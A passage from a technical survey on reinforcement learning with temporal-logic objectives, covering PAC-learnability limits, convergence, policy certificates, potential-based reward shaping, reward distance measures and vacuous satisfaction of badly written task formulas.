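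(1 − p)ᴺ / 2 ≤ c, and therefore N ≥ log(2c) / log(1 − p)

For c = 0.1, the learner needs at least 16 samples if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The designer doesn't know p, so no N is certain to be enough. The argument applies even to a learner that can sample any action in any state without traveling there.

Alur and colleagues independently proved the same for safety, under a more lenient guarantee. Their learner outputs a new policy after every sample, indefinitely, and the guarantee limits only how many of these policies may be worse than ε-optimal. In their environments, the agent can stay in one room or move permanently to another. One room is always safe, and an accident occurs in the other with probability δ at each step. The environments differ in which room is safe.

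Suppose that a learner outputs at most N poor policies, except with probability 0.1, and that ε is below 1/2.

1. Choose δ so small that, in either environment, the first 2N + 1 samples include no accident with probability at least 0.9. For N = 1,000,000, δ = 5 · 10⁻⁸ is small enough.
2. Without an accident, the learner gets the same samples as in a third environment where both rooms are safe. Run it there. With probability at least 0.8, at most N of its first 2N + 1 policies are poor for the first environment, and the same is true for the second.
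3. Every policy is poor for at least one of the two environments, so at least N + 1 of the 2N + 1 policies must be poor for one of them. The two events in step 2 therefore exclude each other, but their probabilities add up to at least 1.6, which is impossible.

### Which tasks have a PAC guarantee

Yang and colleagues prove that a learner can have a PAC guarantee for an LTL task exactly when the task is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. For a finitary task, the learner can receive a reward of 1 at the last of these steps if the run satisfies the task, and use an existing PAC algorithm for fixed-horizon rewards. A PAC guarantee is therefore possible for "reach the dock within 100 steps" but not for "eventually reach the dock".

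To prove that every non-finitary task is unlearnable, Yang and colleagues show that each one has a repeating sequence of labels whose outcome is never settled. Either the sequence satisfies the task but a switch to some other sequence, however late, causes failure, or the sequence fails the task but a switch, however late, can still bring success. For "always safe", the repeating label is "safe", and the switch is to "unsafe". They put the repeating sequence on a loop in front of the gate. Once the gate opens, one side continues the sequence and the other makes the switch. Doing the task then requires getting through the gate on the right side, so the lower bound on N carries over.

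They also tested the learning algorithms of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their co-authors. In the environment with the gate, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and N from 10 to 100,000, and estimated how often each algorithm produced a policy within 0.1 of optimal. The number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell. The proof of the theorem doesn't depend on these experiments, but they show that the problem appears at ordinary values of p.

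*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a condition that covers objectives with graded scores. An objective is *uniformly continuous* if, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Every such objective has a PAC guarantee, because the learner can ignore what happens after step H. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards after the first 66 steps total less than 0.01, so H = 66 is enough for ε = 0.01.

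An LTL task gives every run a score of 0 or 1, so two scores within 0.5 of each other must be equal. The task is therefore uniformly continuous exactly when it is finitary, which agrees with the earlier theorem. For objectives in general, uniform continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. If an algorithm can also compute the score to any desired accuracy, the objective is learnable with limited computation as well as a limited number of samples.

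Yang and colleagues apply the condition to discounted reward machines, geometric LTL, and Bozkurt and colleagues' reward with two discount factors. The value of this last reward approaches the satisfaction probability as the discount factors approach 1. For any fixed discount factors, a learner can have a PAC guarantee for the reward, but that guarantee doesn't extend to the task.

Yang and colleagues conjectured in their earlier paper that all such approximations are PAC-learnable at fixed settings. They included the scheme of Hahn and co-authors, in which each acceptance may send the agent to a rewarding sink. The conjecture can't be right for that scheme, because for the task "reach a goal" the probability of reaching the sink equals the satisfaction probability at every setting, so the two are equally hard to learn.

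### Why this doesn't contradict the robust translation

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives a robust translation to limit-average reward machines, so it may seem that a learner could get a PAC guarantee for safety by using a PAC algorithm for limit averages.

No PAC algorithm exists for limit-average rewards. If one did, the robust translation from safety objectives to limit-average rewards would give safety a PAC guarantee, which is impossible. A robust translation therefore doesn't make good policies any easier to find. The theorem against robust reductions doesn't rule out this translation, because the theorem concerns stable objectives and limit averages are not stable.

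Discounted rewards are PAC-learnable, but Alur and colleagues point out that even a robust reduction to them would not automatically have given a PAC guarantee, because the accuracy the learner needs may depend on P.

### Guarantees that need extra knowledge

The proofs depend on events that can be arbitrarily rare. A designer who knows a lower bound on their probability may still get a PAC guarantee.

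Suppose we know that every nonzero transition probability is at least 0.01. In the three-state environment, δ is then either 0 or at least 0.01. If a₁ has kept the agent safe 688 times in a row, the learner can conclude that δ is 0, because the probability of such a streak is below 0.001 when δ = 0.01. Algorithms by Brázdil and others (2014) and by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) use a known smallest transition probability in this way.

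Other algorithms need a bound on time. Fu and Topcu (2014) and Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024) assume the learner knows a *mixing time*, which measures how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) use the *expected conditional distance*, the expected number of steps to the goal on runs that reach it. In the environment with the gate, this distance is 1/p, so a learner that knows it also knows roughly how long to wait for the gate to open.

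Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, work out how much of this knowledge is necessary. Their agent must visit one set of states infinitely often with the highest possible probability, while visiting another set infinitely often with at least a given probability. The learner can sample any action in any state. For each such pair, apart from logarithmic factors, it needs about

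1/p + B/ε²

samples. Here p is a known lower bound on certain nonzero transition probabilities. B is a bound on the *transient time*, the expected number of steps before the agent enters a group of states where it stays for good. With p = 0.001, B = 100 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are 1,000 and 1,000,000, so the rare transitions add little to the total. With p = 10⁻⁹, they dominate it.

B alone is enough for reaching a goal, where the agent can stop once it arrives. Wagner and colleagues prove that the term 1/p is unavoidable when the task is to visit a place infinitely often. For example, a robot may have to choose between two sealed rooms, only one of which has a hatch that opens with probability p at each step and lets the robot visit its charger before returning. The robot settles as soon as it picks a room, so B is tiny, but finding out which room has the hatch takes about 1/p samples.

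All of these guarantees depend on the designer supplying a correct lower bound on the smallest nonzero transition probability. An engineer may have a reliable lower bound for the failure rate of a valve, but the designer's bound has to cover every transition, including those that nobody has thought of.

### Convergence in the limit

Without extra knowledge, a learner can still *converge in the limit*, meaning it produces a sequence of policies whose values approach the best possible value with probability 1. Q-learning does this for discounted rewards. Le and colleagues give an algorithm that does it for limit averages in every finite MDP, and their translation extends the result to every ω-regular task.

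The algorithm works in rounds. In round k, it calls a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards with these settings:

- a discount factor of 1 − 1/k
- an allowed error of 1/k
- an allowed probability of failure of 1/k²

The failure probabilities add up to less than 1.65 over all rounds, so the expected number of failed rounds is finite. Therefore, with probability 1, only finitely many rounds fail. After the last failure, the policy from each round k has a discounted value within 1/k of the best.

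These policies also eventually have the best limit average. Suppose a policy's limit average is g below the best. With a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, this lowers its total discounted reward by about g · k. Higher early rewards may make up for some of this loss, but that advantage stays bounded while g · k keeps growing. For example, if g is 0.01 and the early advantage is worth 50, the worse policy can look better until about round 5,000. After that, its net loss soon exceeds the allowed error, and the algorithm no longer returns it.

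There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so this eventually rules out all the suboptimal ones. Le and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, every policy from some round onward is optimal. They state this for all memoryless policies, but it holds only for deterministic ones. Suppose an agent can earn 1 or 0 at each step, and in round k the learner returns a policy that chooses 0 with probability 1/k². Each policy loses only 1/k in discounted reward, so it meets the requirement, but none is exactly optimal. The policies' limit averages still converge to the best value.

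Nobody can tell from the outputs when the last bad round has passed. At any time, the learner may hold a policy that is certain to fail. The impossibility theorems imply that no one can compute a safe waiting time in advance without information about P.

### Guessing the smallest probability

Palasamudram and colleagues developed an algorithm for reaching a goal that needs no reward. A learner could have a PAC guarantee if the smallest nonzero transition probability were known, so the algorithm guesses this probability and lowers the guess at each stage. In stage k, the guess, the allowed error and the allowed probability of failure are all 1/2ᵏ.

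1. The agent runs many simulations, mostly taking the actions that looked best in the previous stage and sometimes acting at random. The learner counts how often each action led to each next state.
2. The learner uses the counts to compute a cautious lower estimate for each transition probability. If an action led to the goal 600 times out of 1,000 and to a pit 400 times, the lower estimates are about 0.557 and 0.357, each with at most a 5% chance of error.
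3. It computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching the goal from each state. The lower bound treats the unassigned probability, here 0.086, as failure, and the upper bound treats it as success. For this action, the bounds are 0.557 and 0.643.
4. It returns a deterministic memoryless policy based on the upper bounds.

Before the third step, the learner merges each end component into a single state. Otherwise, two states that lead to each other could both keep an upper bound of 1 indefinitely, each justified only by the other's bound. To decide that a group of states is closed, the learner must have tried each action often enough that it would probably have seen any exit that has at least the guessed probability.

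Once the guess is at or below the true smallest probability, every stage has a PAC guarantee. Once the allowed error is also smaller than the gap between the best deterministic memoryless policy and the next best, a policy within that error must be optimal. With a smallest probability of 0.01 and a gap of 0.001, the first condition is met at stage 7 and the second at stage 10. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the learner outputs only optimal policies from some stage onward.

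Palasamudram and colleagues describe this as stronger than the result of Le and colleagues, which they read as showing only convergence in value. But the theorem of Le and colleagues also gives exact optimality from some round onward, at least for deterministic policies. Palasamudram and colleagues add that the critical stage depends on recognisable features of the environment. If all transition probabilities are rational, a formula bounds the gap from below. The bound is tiny, though. For five states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, it is about 10⁻²⁹, and the allowed error becomes that small only at stage 97.

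The proof can also require an enormous number of simulations. It relies on a lower bound for the probability of seeing the rarest transition in one simulation. With 20 states, two actions, a guess of 1/8 and entirely random exploration, this bound is about 10⁻²⁴. Palasamudram and colleagues therefore made practical adjustments for their experiments, which used nine models from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set. They ran ten trials of up to 36 hours on each model. The success probability of the learned policy settled at stage 2 in the median model and at stage 2.3 on average. In a model of the dining philosophers problem, the policy settled at stage 2, but the bounds on its value only began to converge around stage 16. So the learner may find a good policy long before it can prove the policy is good.

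### Learning without a model or a discount

The learner of Palasamudram and colleagues has to store an estimate for every combination of state, action and next state. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, present an algorithm called Quasar that stores only one value estimate and one visit count for each state and action. The value estimate Q(s, a) is for the probability of reaching the goal. It is fixed at 1 in goal states and at 0 in other states where an episode ends, and starts at 0 everywhere else. After each step from s to s′, Quasar makes the update

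Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a step size that shrinks with the number of visits. This is Q-learning with a discount factor of 1.

Ordinary Q-learning converges because discounting shrinks the errors with each update. Quasar relies instead on the assumption that no end component contains a non-terminal state, so that every episode eventually ends, whatever the agent does. Let T(s) be the longest expected time to the end of an episode from s under any policy, and divide the error at each state by T(s). Chang and Bansal prove that an exact update shrinks the largest of these weighted errors by a factor of at most

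β = 1 − 1 / max T(s)

If the longest expected time is 100 steps, β is 0.99 and acts much like a discount factor of 0.99. But β doesn't change which policies are optimal, and the learner doesn't need to know it. With suitable step sizes and continued exploration, the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1, and the policies that choose the action with the highest estimate eventually become exactly optimal.

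This doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorems. The environment with the gate satisfies the assumption, because every press may open the gate. Quasar therefore converges there, but T is 1/p at the gate, so we can't say how long convergence will take without knowing p.

Chang and Bansal tested Quasar on the same nine models, with five random seeds each and a 36-hour limit. They compared it with an older learner, using the published code of Palasamudram and colleagues, by counting the samples each needed to keep the error in the starting state's value below 0.01. A version of Quasar that replays each episode backwards reached this accuracy on all nine models, while the older learner reached it on only two. On those two, Quasar needed 5 and 7 samples, and the older learner needed 28 million and 930 million.

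These numbers overstate how well Quasar learns. In six of the nine models, the best success probability is exactly 1. With backward replay, the first visit to a state and action replaces the estimate with the value of the next state, so a single successful episode sets the starting state's estimate to 1, even if the true probability is 0.5. In a seventh model, the best probability is 0.00002, so the initial estimate of 0 is already accurate enough. The other two models are better tests. Quasar needed about 10,000 samples for the model with a best probability of 0.551 and about 10 million for the one with 0.5. Its final errors were 0.00001 and 0.0005, compared with 0.062 and 0.041 for the older learner.

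The comparison is also between estimated values, not policies. For the older learner's estimate, Chang and Bansal used the midpoint between its two bounds, which can be far from the true value long after the learner's policy has become optimal.

Three of the models violated Quasar's assumption, so Chang and Bansal merged the end components in those models before training. Every MDP can be simplified this way if one knows which transitions are possible. But a learner with only samples may mistake a group of states with a rare exit for a closed one, so this approach leaves the general problem open.

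### Performance during learning

Convergence in the limit concerns the policies a learner outputs, not how the agent behaves while it learns. Quasar's agent, for example, keeps exploring at random. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025) instead give a guarantee about *regret* for LTL tasks. Regret is the total amount by which the agent's policies fall short of the best possible value. An algorithm is regret-free if the average shortfall per episode tends to 0.

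As Palasamudram and colleagues point out, such a learner may use a suboptimal policy infinitely often. For example, in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it could use a policy that always fails. After n episodes it would have done so about √n times, so the average shortfall would still tend to 0.

Aiming for low regret doesn't avoid the impossibility theorems either. If we could compute a bound on the average shortfall without knowing anything about P, we could run the learner until the bound was small enough and then pick one of its past policies at random. That would give a PAC guarantee, which only finitary tasks have.

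### Checking a policy after learning

A designer who can't be sure that the learner has succeeded may be able to check the policy it returns. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, do this with a function W that assigns a non-negative number to each state. They split the task into conditions of the form "if the agent visits A infinitely often, it also visits B infinitely often", where A and B are sets of states. Conditions of this form can express every ω-regular task on the product of environment and automaton. W certifies one such condition if

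- the agent starts in a set of states that it never leaves under the policy,
- in states of that set that belong to A but not B, the expected value of W falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 at the next step, and
- in states of that set outside both A and B, the expected value of W doesn't rise.

W may rise in B. If the agent stopped visiting B but kept visiting A, W would keep falling by at least ε on average, which can't continue forever because W is never negative. So the policy satisfies the condition with probability 1.

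Abate and colleagues prove that W can be built from a discounted value function. The reward is 1 in B and in any state from which the agent will never visit A or B again, and 0 elsewhere. If V is the policy's value function, then W = 1/(1 − γ) − V is a certificate, provided that the policy succeeds almost surely and the expected time to the next reward is bounded. Suppose a guard must visit a gate infinitely often and walks back and forth between the gate and a hut. Let A contain both places and B only the gate. With γ = 0.9, W is about 5.26 at the hut and 4.74 at the gate, so it falls on the way to the gate, as required. A discounted reward can therefore be used to certify a successful policy, even though it need not be faithful to the task when used as the reward to maximise.

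A second design by Abate and colleagues can be built from the task alone, without knowing the states from which the agent will never visit A or B again. They tested both designs in a small grid world and confirmed the results with a model checker. Their theorems also cover continuous state spaces, where exact checking is much harder.

A certificate proves that a policy is optimal, since no policy can succeed with probability greater than 1. But if the best policy succeeds 95% of the time, it has no such certificate. Checking the conditions also requires information about P. In the three-state environment, "always take a₁" has a certificate if δ is 0 and none if δ is 10⁻⁹, because the agent then eventually leaves the safe state. A learner that has only samples can't tell these cases apart with certainty.

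### When the agent cannot see the state

All the guarantees so far assume that the agent observes the current state. In a *partially observable* MDP, it gets only an observation, which several states may share. It must therefore act on a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it may be in.

*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) gives an example in which the agent should visit either of two target states infinitely often. Each target belongs to an accepting end component with one other state. In the first component, the two states look the same but need different actions, and the wrong action in the target leads to a dead end. In the second, the same action works in both states. A reward of 1 in every state of both components makes them look equally good. They are equally good under full observation, but an agent that can't tell the states apart can succeed with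 certainty only in the second component.

Partial observation makes the problem harder even when P is known. No algorithm can decide in general whether some policy has a probability above 0 of visiting a place infinitely often, and none can compute the highest such probability. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can, in general, compute a reward on beliefs whose highest expected total equals this probability.

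An algorithm can still decide whether some policy succeeds with probability 1, because this depends only on which states the agent considers possible, not on how likely they are. Zhou and colleagues base their reward on sets of states from which a single policy is certain to succeed, whichever state in the set is the true one. If the agent gives such a set a probability of 0.7, its reward is at least 0.7, and it can succeed with at least that probability by following the set's policy. The best achievable probability may be higher, but their method can't certify the difference.

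## Which additions to a reward leave its optimal policies unchanged?

If a reward comes only with success, a learner that starts by acting at random may never receive it. Cloete and colleagues train a robot arm to hold a particular cube at a given position and angle. Random movements almost never achieve this, and without extra help the arm's success rate stays near zero. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called *reward shaping*. But these added rewards can change which policies are optimal, so a faithful reward may stop being faithful.

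### A bonus that pays for going in circles

Suppose a robot starts in a hall. It can step from the hall to a doorway, and from the doorway to its dock or back to the hall. Docking earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. Going straight to the dock is worth 0.9, and never docking is worth 0.

To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for every step towards the dock. Going straight there now earns 0.3 + 0.9 · 1.3 = 1.47. A robot that walks back and forth between the hall and the doorway earns the bonus at every second step:

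0.3 + 0.9² · 0.3 + 0.9⁴ · 0.3 + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.58

So the optimal policy is never to dock. A bonus below about 0.27 would have left the optimal policy unchanged here, but with γ = 0.99 the limit is only about 0.02.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

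### Shaping with a potential

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave a general remedy in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the basic result back to work by Porteus in 1975.

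To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over the first T steps of a run. Step t contributes γᵗ⁺¹ · Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗ · Φ(sₜ), and the first part cancels against the second part of the next step. Only the two ends remain:

γᵀ · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to 0 as T grows. The return of every infinite run from s₀ therefore falls by exactly Φ(s₀), regardless of what the agent does or what the transition probabilities P are.

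For the robot, let Φ be 0.3 at the doorway and 0 in the hall and at the dock.

| | Original reward | With the bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to doorway | 0 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Doorway to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Doorway to dock | 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Total for going straight to the dock | 0.9 | 1.47 | 0.9 |
| Total for walking back and forth | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |

The robot still gets a bonus for its first step, but it loses that bonus when it turns round. Because Φ is 0 in the hall, both totals are the same as without shaping.

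Shaping shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so it preserves the whole ranking of policies and the differences between their values. If the original reward was faithful or robust, the shaped reward is too, with the same tolerances.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that potential-based shaping can add reward around a loop, contrary to a common explanation of why it leaves optimal policies unchanged. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −10 everywhere, every step adds 1 to the reward, including the steps of a loop. The optimal policies stay the same because the additions have a discounted total of 10 on every infinite run.

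Shaping changes how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial value estimates are higher by Φ. A potential is thus a first guess at the values. Klassen points out that the best guess would be the optimal values, but computing those requires P. A poor guess can slow learning, though the optimal policies stay the same.

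### Why no other addition is safe in general

Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. If an added reward does not come from a potential, then for some transition function P and some original reward, it makes a suboptimal policy optimal. This happens because such an addition gives different totals to two runs from the same start. If the run with the smaller addition earns slightly more of the original reward, the addition can make the other run's total higher.

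The converse applies to additions that must leave the optimal policies unchanged for every original reward. If the designer has already fixed the reward, other additions may also be safe. For example, adding the reward to itself doubles it, which changes no optimal policy, although the added term usually doesn't come from a potential.

The original proof also assumes that the designer knows nothing about P, so any state might lead directly to any other. In practice, a designer usually knows that some transitions are impossible, such as a robot jumping across a building. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves that this knowledge often doesn't allow any more additions. Suppose that whenever a state has two possible successors, two different actions might lead to them, one to each. Then potentials still give the only additions that preserve the optimal policies for every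 original reward and every P the designer hasn't ruled out.

Without the condition, other additions can preserve the optimal policies. If every run begins with a lottery that the agent can't influence, a bonus for one of its outcomes doesn't change which policies are optimal.

### When the episode ends

The proof lets T go to infinity, but many training runs stop after finitely many steps. This leaves the term γᵀ · Φ(s_T), which depends on where the agent ends up. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, entering the first earns a shaped reward of 1,000γ, and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the first state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, even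 though the second has the higher original reward.

The solution is to set the potential to 0 in the state where an episode ends, even if it ends only because time has run out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

Adding 1 to every reward can change which policies are optimal when episodes can end. With γ = 0.9, if the robot in the hall gets an extra 1 per step until it docks, it earns an extra 10 by never docking and only 2.8 by going straight there. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that adding 1 to every reward amounts to shaping with a constant potential, which is −10 here. To keep the optimal policies unchanged, the dock needs a potential of 0, which raises the extra reward for the final step from 1 to 10 and makes the two policies' total extra rewards equal.

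Setting the shaping reward to 0 on the last step of an episode is not enough to preserve the optimal policies, because the potential of the state before that step remains in the return. Grześ points this out about his own earlier proposal. *AtomicRL* (2026), a method for long robotic tasks, nevertheless sets the shaping reward to 0 on the last step, including when time runs out. Its potential measures how many subtasks the robot has completed and how far it has got with the current one. A robot that runs out of time therefore keeps some reward for partial progress, which could favour a policy that reliably gets halfway over one that finishes more often. *AtomicRL* also changes the weight of the shaping reward gradually during training, and the bias disappears if the weight falls to 0.

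Krsmanović and Finkbeiner deliberately use both kinds of ending. Their main term keeps its final potential, so the margin by which a run succeeds becomes part of the objective. A second term rewards progress on each of several parallel subtasks and has a final potential of 0, so it guides the learner without changing the objective.

### The discount and the limit average

The shaping reward must use the same γ as the learner. If the designer omits γ and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to a discounted reward, the potentials no longer cancel. The agent in effect earns (1 − γ) · Φ(s) for each state it visits after the first, so it gains by spending time where the potential is high. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 3 at the doorway, walking back and forth earns (3 − 0.9 · 3) / 0.19 ≈ 1.58, while docking earns 3 + 0.9 · (1 − 3) = 1.2.

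The learning algorithm of Le and colleagues raises its discount factor in every round, so the shaping reward would have to change with it. Schemes that discount only when the automaton accepts do not discount waiting, so the leftover term need not vanish. A failing run's return can then include part of the potential of the place where it settles.

When policies are judged by their limit-average reward, adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. After t steps the added rewards sum to Φ(sₜ) − Φ(s₀), and this sum divided by t tends to 0. Adding the discounted version, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), can change which policies are optimal. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1 at the dock, a robot that stays there would lose 0.1 per step, which lowers its average reward by 0.1.

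Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, developed shaping for average rewards and built the potential from advice written in temporal logic. In one example, a cleaning robot earns reward for finding rubbish, which appears more often near people, and the advice is to always keep a person in view. The potential is higher for actions after which the robot can be sure to keep following the advice. Strictly following this advice would be a mistake, because rubbish would pile up elsewhere. In experiments with imperfect advice, the shaped learner still found the optimal policy, and did so faster than a learner without advice. A learner forbidden to violate the advice never found the optimal policy.

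Their potential depends on the action as well as the state. With discounting, the amount left over at the start is Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's choice of a₀, so the learner has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates before it picks an action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes how such extensions can go wrong. In 2015, Harutyunyan and others published a way to convert any reward into shaping with a potential that depends on the action and the time. In 2022, Behboudian and others showed that this method can change the optimal policy, and proposed instead phasing out the hints by the end of training.

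### Changes that depend on the transition probabilities

Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves its optimal policies unchanged, whatever P is. If P is known and fixed, many other changes to the reward do too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all of them for discounted rewards.

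One kind is *redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Suppose an action leads to the dock with probability 0.8 and into a pit otherwise. Rewards of 1 for the dock and 0 for the pit give an expected reward of 0.8. Rewards of −1 for the dock and 8 for the pit give the same expected reward, since 0.8 · (−1) + 0.2 · 8 = 0.8. The second reward function favors the pit, but it has the same optimal policies as the first. However, if the chance of falling into the pit rises to 0.3, the expected reward rises to 1.7 under the second function and falls to 0.7 under the first.

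Skalse and colleagues prove that if a reward differs from the true one only by redistribution under a simulator's transition probabilities, its expected rewards can be arbitrary wherever the real environment's probabilities differ from the simulator's. A faithful reward has to work for every transition function P, so its designer can't rely on redistribution.

The most general change replaces the reward R₁ by any R₂ for which some function Ψ satisfies

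E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γ · Ψ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under R₁. Ψ then gives the optimal values under the new reward. In other words, the designer may change the values freely as long as the same actions come out best. But checking this requires both P and the optimal actions.

| Change | Optimal policies unchanged | Ranking of all policies unchanged |
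|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | for every P | for every P |
| Shaping with a potential | for every P | for every P |
| Redistribution | for the given P | for the given P |
| Any change that keeps the same actions best | for the given P | not always |

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Many designers learn a reward from human judgments and then want to compare it with a reference. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading, because two rewards can look very different and still have the same optimal policies. Gleave and colleagues therefore propose a distance called EPIC, which ignores shaping and scaling. It first replaces each reward R by

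R(s, a, s′) + E[ γ · R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ · R(S, A, S′) ]

where the states S and S′ and the action A are drawn at random from fixed distributions that don't depend on P. Any potential cancels out of this expression. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two resulting rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

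Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for reward B loses at most

16 · K · ‖R_A‖ · EPIC / (1 − γ)

when reward A is the true one. ‖R_A‖ measures the size of A's rewards. K says how much more often the optimal policies might make a transition than the chosen distribution does. With a uniform distribution, K is at most |S|² · |A|, whatever P is.

The bound is very loose, however. With 20 states, two actions and γ = 0.9, K can be 800. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10. With ‖R_A‖ = 0.5, the bound is below that maximum only if the distance is below about 0.00016. There is no bound in the other direction, because even opposite rewards cause no loss in an environment where actions have no effect.

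Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use distances that depend on P in order to get stronger guarantees. These distances remove redistribution as well as shaping, then rescale the rewards and compare them. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. If a learner switches to a policy whose value under reward B is at least as high, its loss under reward A is at most a constant times the distance times the range of A's values. This bound covers learners that stop short of the optimum, unlike the EPIC bound as first published. There is also a lower bound, so when the distance is large, some such switch causes a large loss under A.

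In tests on random environments with 32 states, STARC's correlation with the actual loss was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Results in a continuous simulated robot arm environment were less convincing. The estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.90, but the true distance is 0. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71, so the estimates could still rank the rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version of the distance scaled between 0 and 1 and puts unrelated rewards at about 0.5, but half the distance between two perpendicular unit vectors is about 0.71.

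EPIC and STARC measure the distance between two discounted rewards, not between a reward and a task. If a reward is unfaithful to the task, any reward at distance 0 from it is equally unfaithful.

### Progress through a task's automaton

A potential can also depend on the task's automaton, since shaping works on the product MDP as on any other. Ng and his co-authors already tried something similar in a grid world where the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. If the agent had completed n of these five subgoals, the potential was

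−((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) · t

where t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. The potential rises from −0.9t at the start to −0.1t when only the goal is left.

In the petrol-station world, where the task is to visit exactly once, the designer could give q₁ (one visit) a potential of 1 and the other two automaton states a potential of 0. With limit averages, the first visit then adds 1 to the reward and the second subtracts 1. The learner gets immediate feedback on both visits, and every policy's limit average stays the same.

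Such a potential only changes when the automaton changes state, so a robot arm that has to pick up a cube gets no guidance on which way to move until it has the cube. Cloete and colleagues use a potential that also rises as the arm gets closer to its current subgoal and falls as it gets closer to something it must avoid. Closeness can mislead when one condition has to be met before another. If the arm has to hold a cube at a target position, a potential based on whichever condition is further from being met draws the gripper to a point between the cube and the target. The designer can mark "holding the cube" as a condition that persists while the arm moves, and the potential then guides the arm to grasp the cube before moving to the target.

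With this potential, success rates on the cube tasks rose from near zero to between 76% and 97%. Shaping made little or no difference in two simpler environments, a walking robot and a grid world, presumably because random exploration already found the subgoals.

Potential-based shaping cannot make an unfaithful reward faithful, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. If discounting makes a robot prefer a risky way of docking to a slow but certain one, shaping with any potential shifts the values of both by the same amount, so the robot still prefers the risky one.

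A shaped reward that "preserves optimality" keeps the optimal policies of the underlying reward, so the underlying reward needs checking too. *RLAF* (2025) describes a baseline method with a potential that is higher in automaton states closer to acceptance. Its underlying reward is −0.1 per step and 10 for completing the task. Without discounting, a policy that always succeeds after 50 steps earns 5, while one that takes two steps and succeeds 80% of the time earns 7.8 on average. The less reliable policy ranks higher, and shaping preserves that ranking. The guarantee of Cloete and colleagues is also relative to the reward of the training method they build on, so if that reward favors speed over reliability, their shaped version does too.

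## What can go wrong when the reward is faithful but the task is badly written?

A faithful reward holds the agent to the task formula but doesn't ensure that the formula matches what the designer wanted. Potential-based shaping keeps the reward's optimal policies, including any bad ones that the designer allowed by mistake.

### A lift that answers every call

Suppose an agent runs the lift in an office building. The proposition *request* is true when someone presses a call button, and *grant* is true when the lift opens its doors for that person. The designer writes "every request is eventually granted":

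G (request → F grant)

The agent can run the lift or switch off the call buttons. There is a 2% chance that the motor has a hidden fault, which will eventually leave someone waiting for ever. Running the lift satisfies the formula with probability 0.98. Switching off the buttons satisfies it with probability 1, because nothing can violate the formula when there are no requests.

Logicians call this *vacuous* satisfaction. The bracketed part is true at every step that has no request. An automaton for the formula needs two states, "nobody is waiting" (accepting) and "somebody is waiting", and it never leaves the accepting state when the buttons are off.

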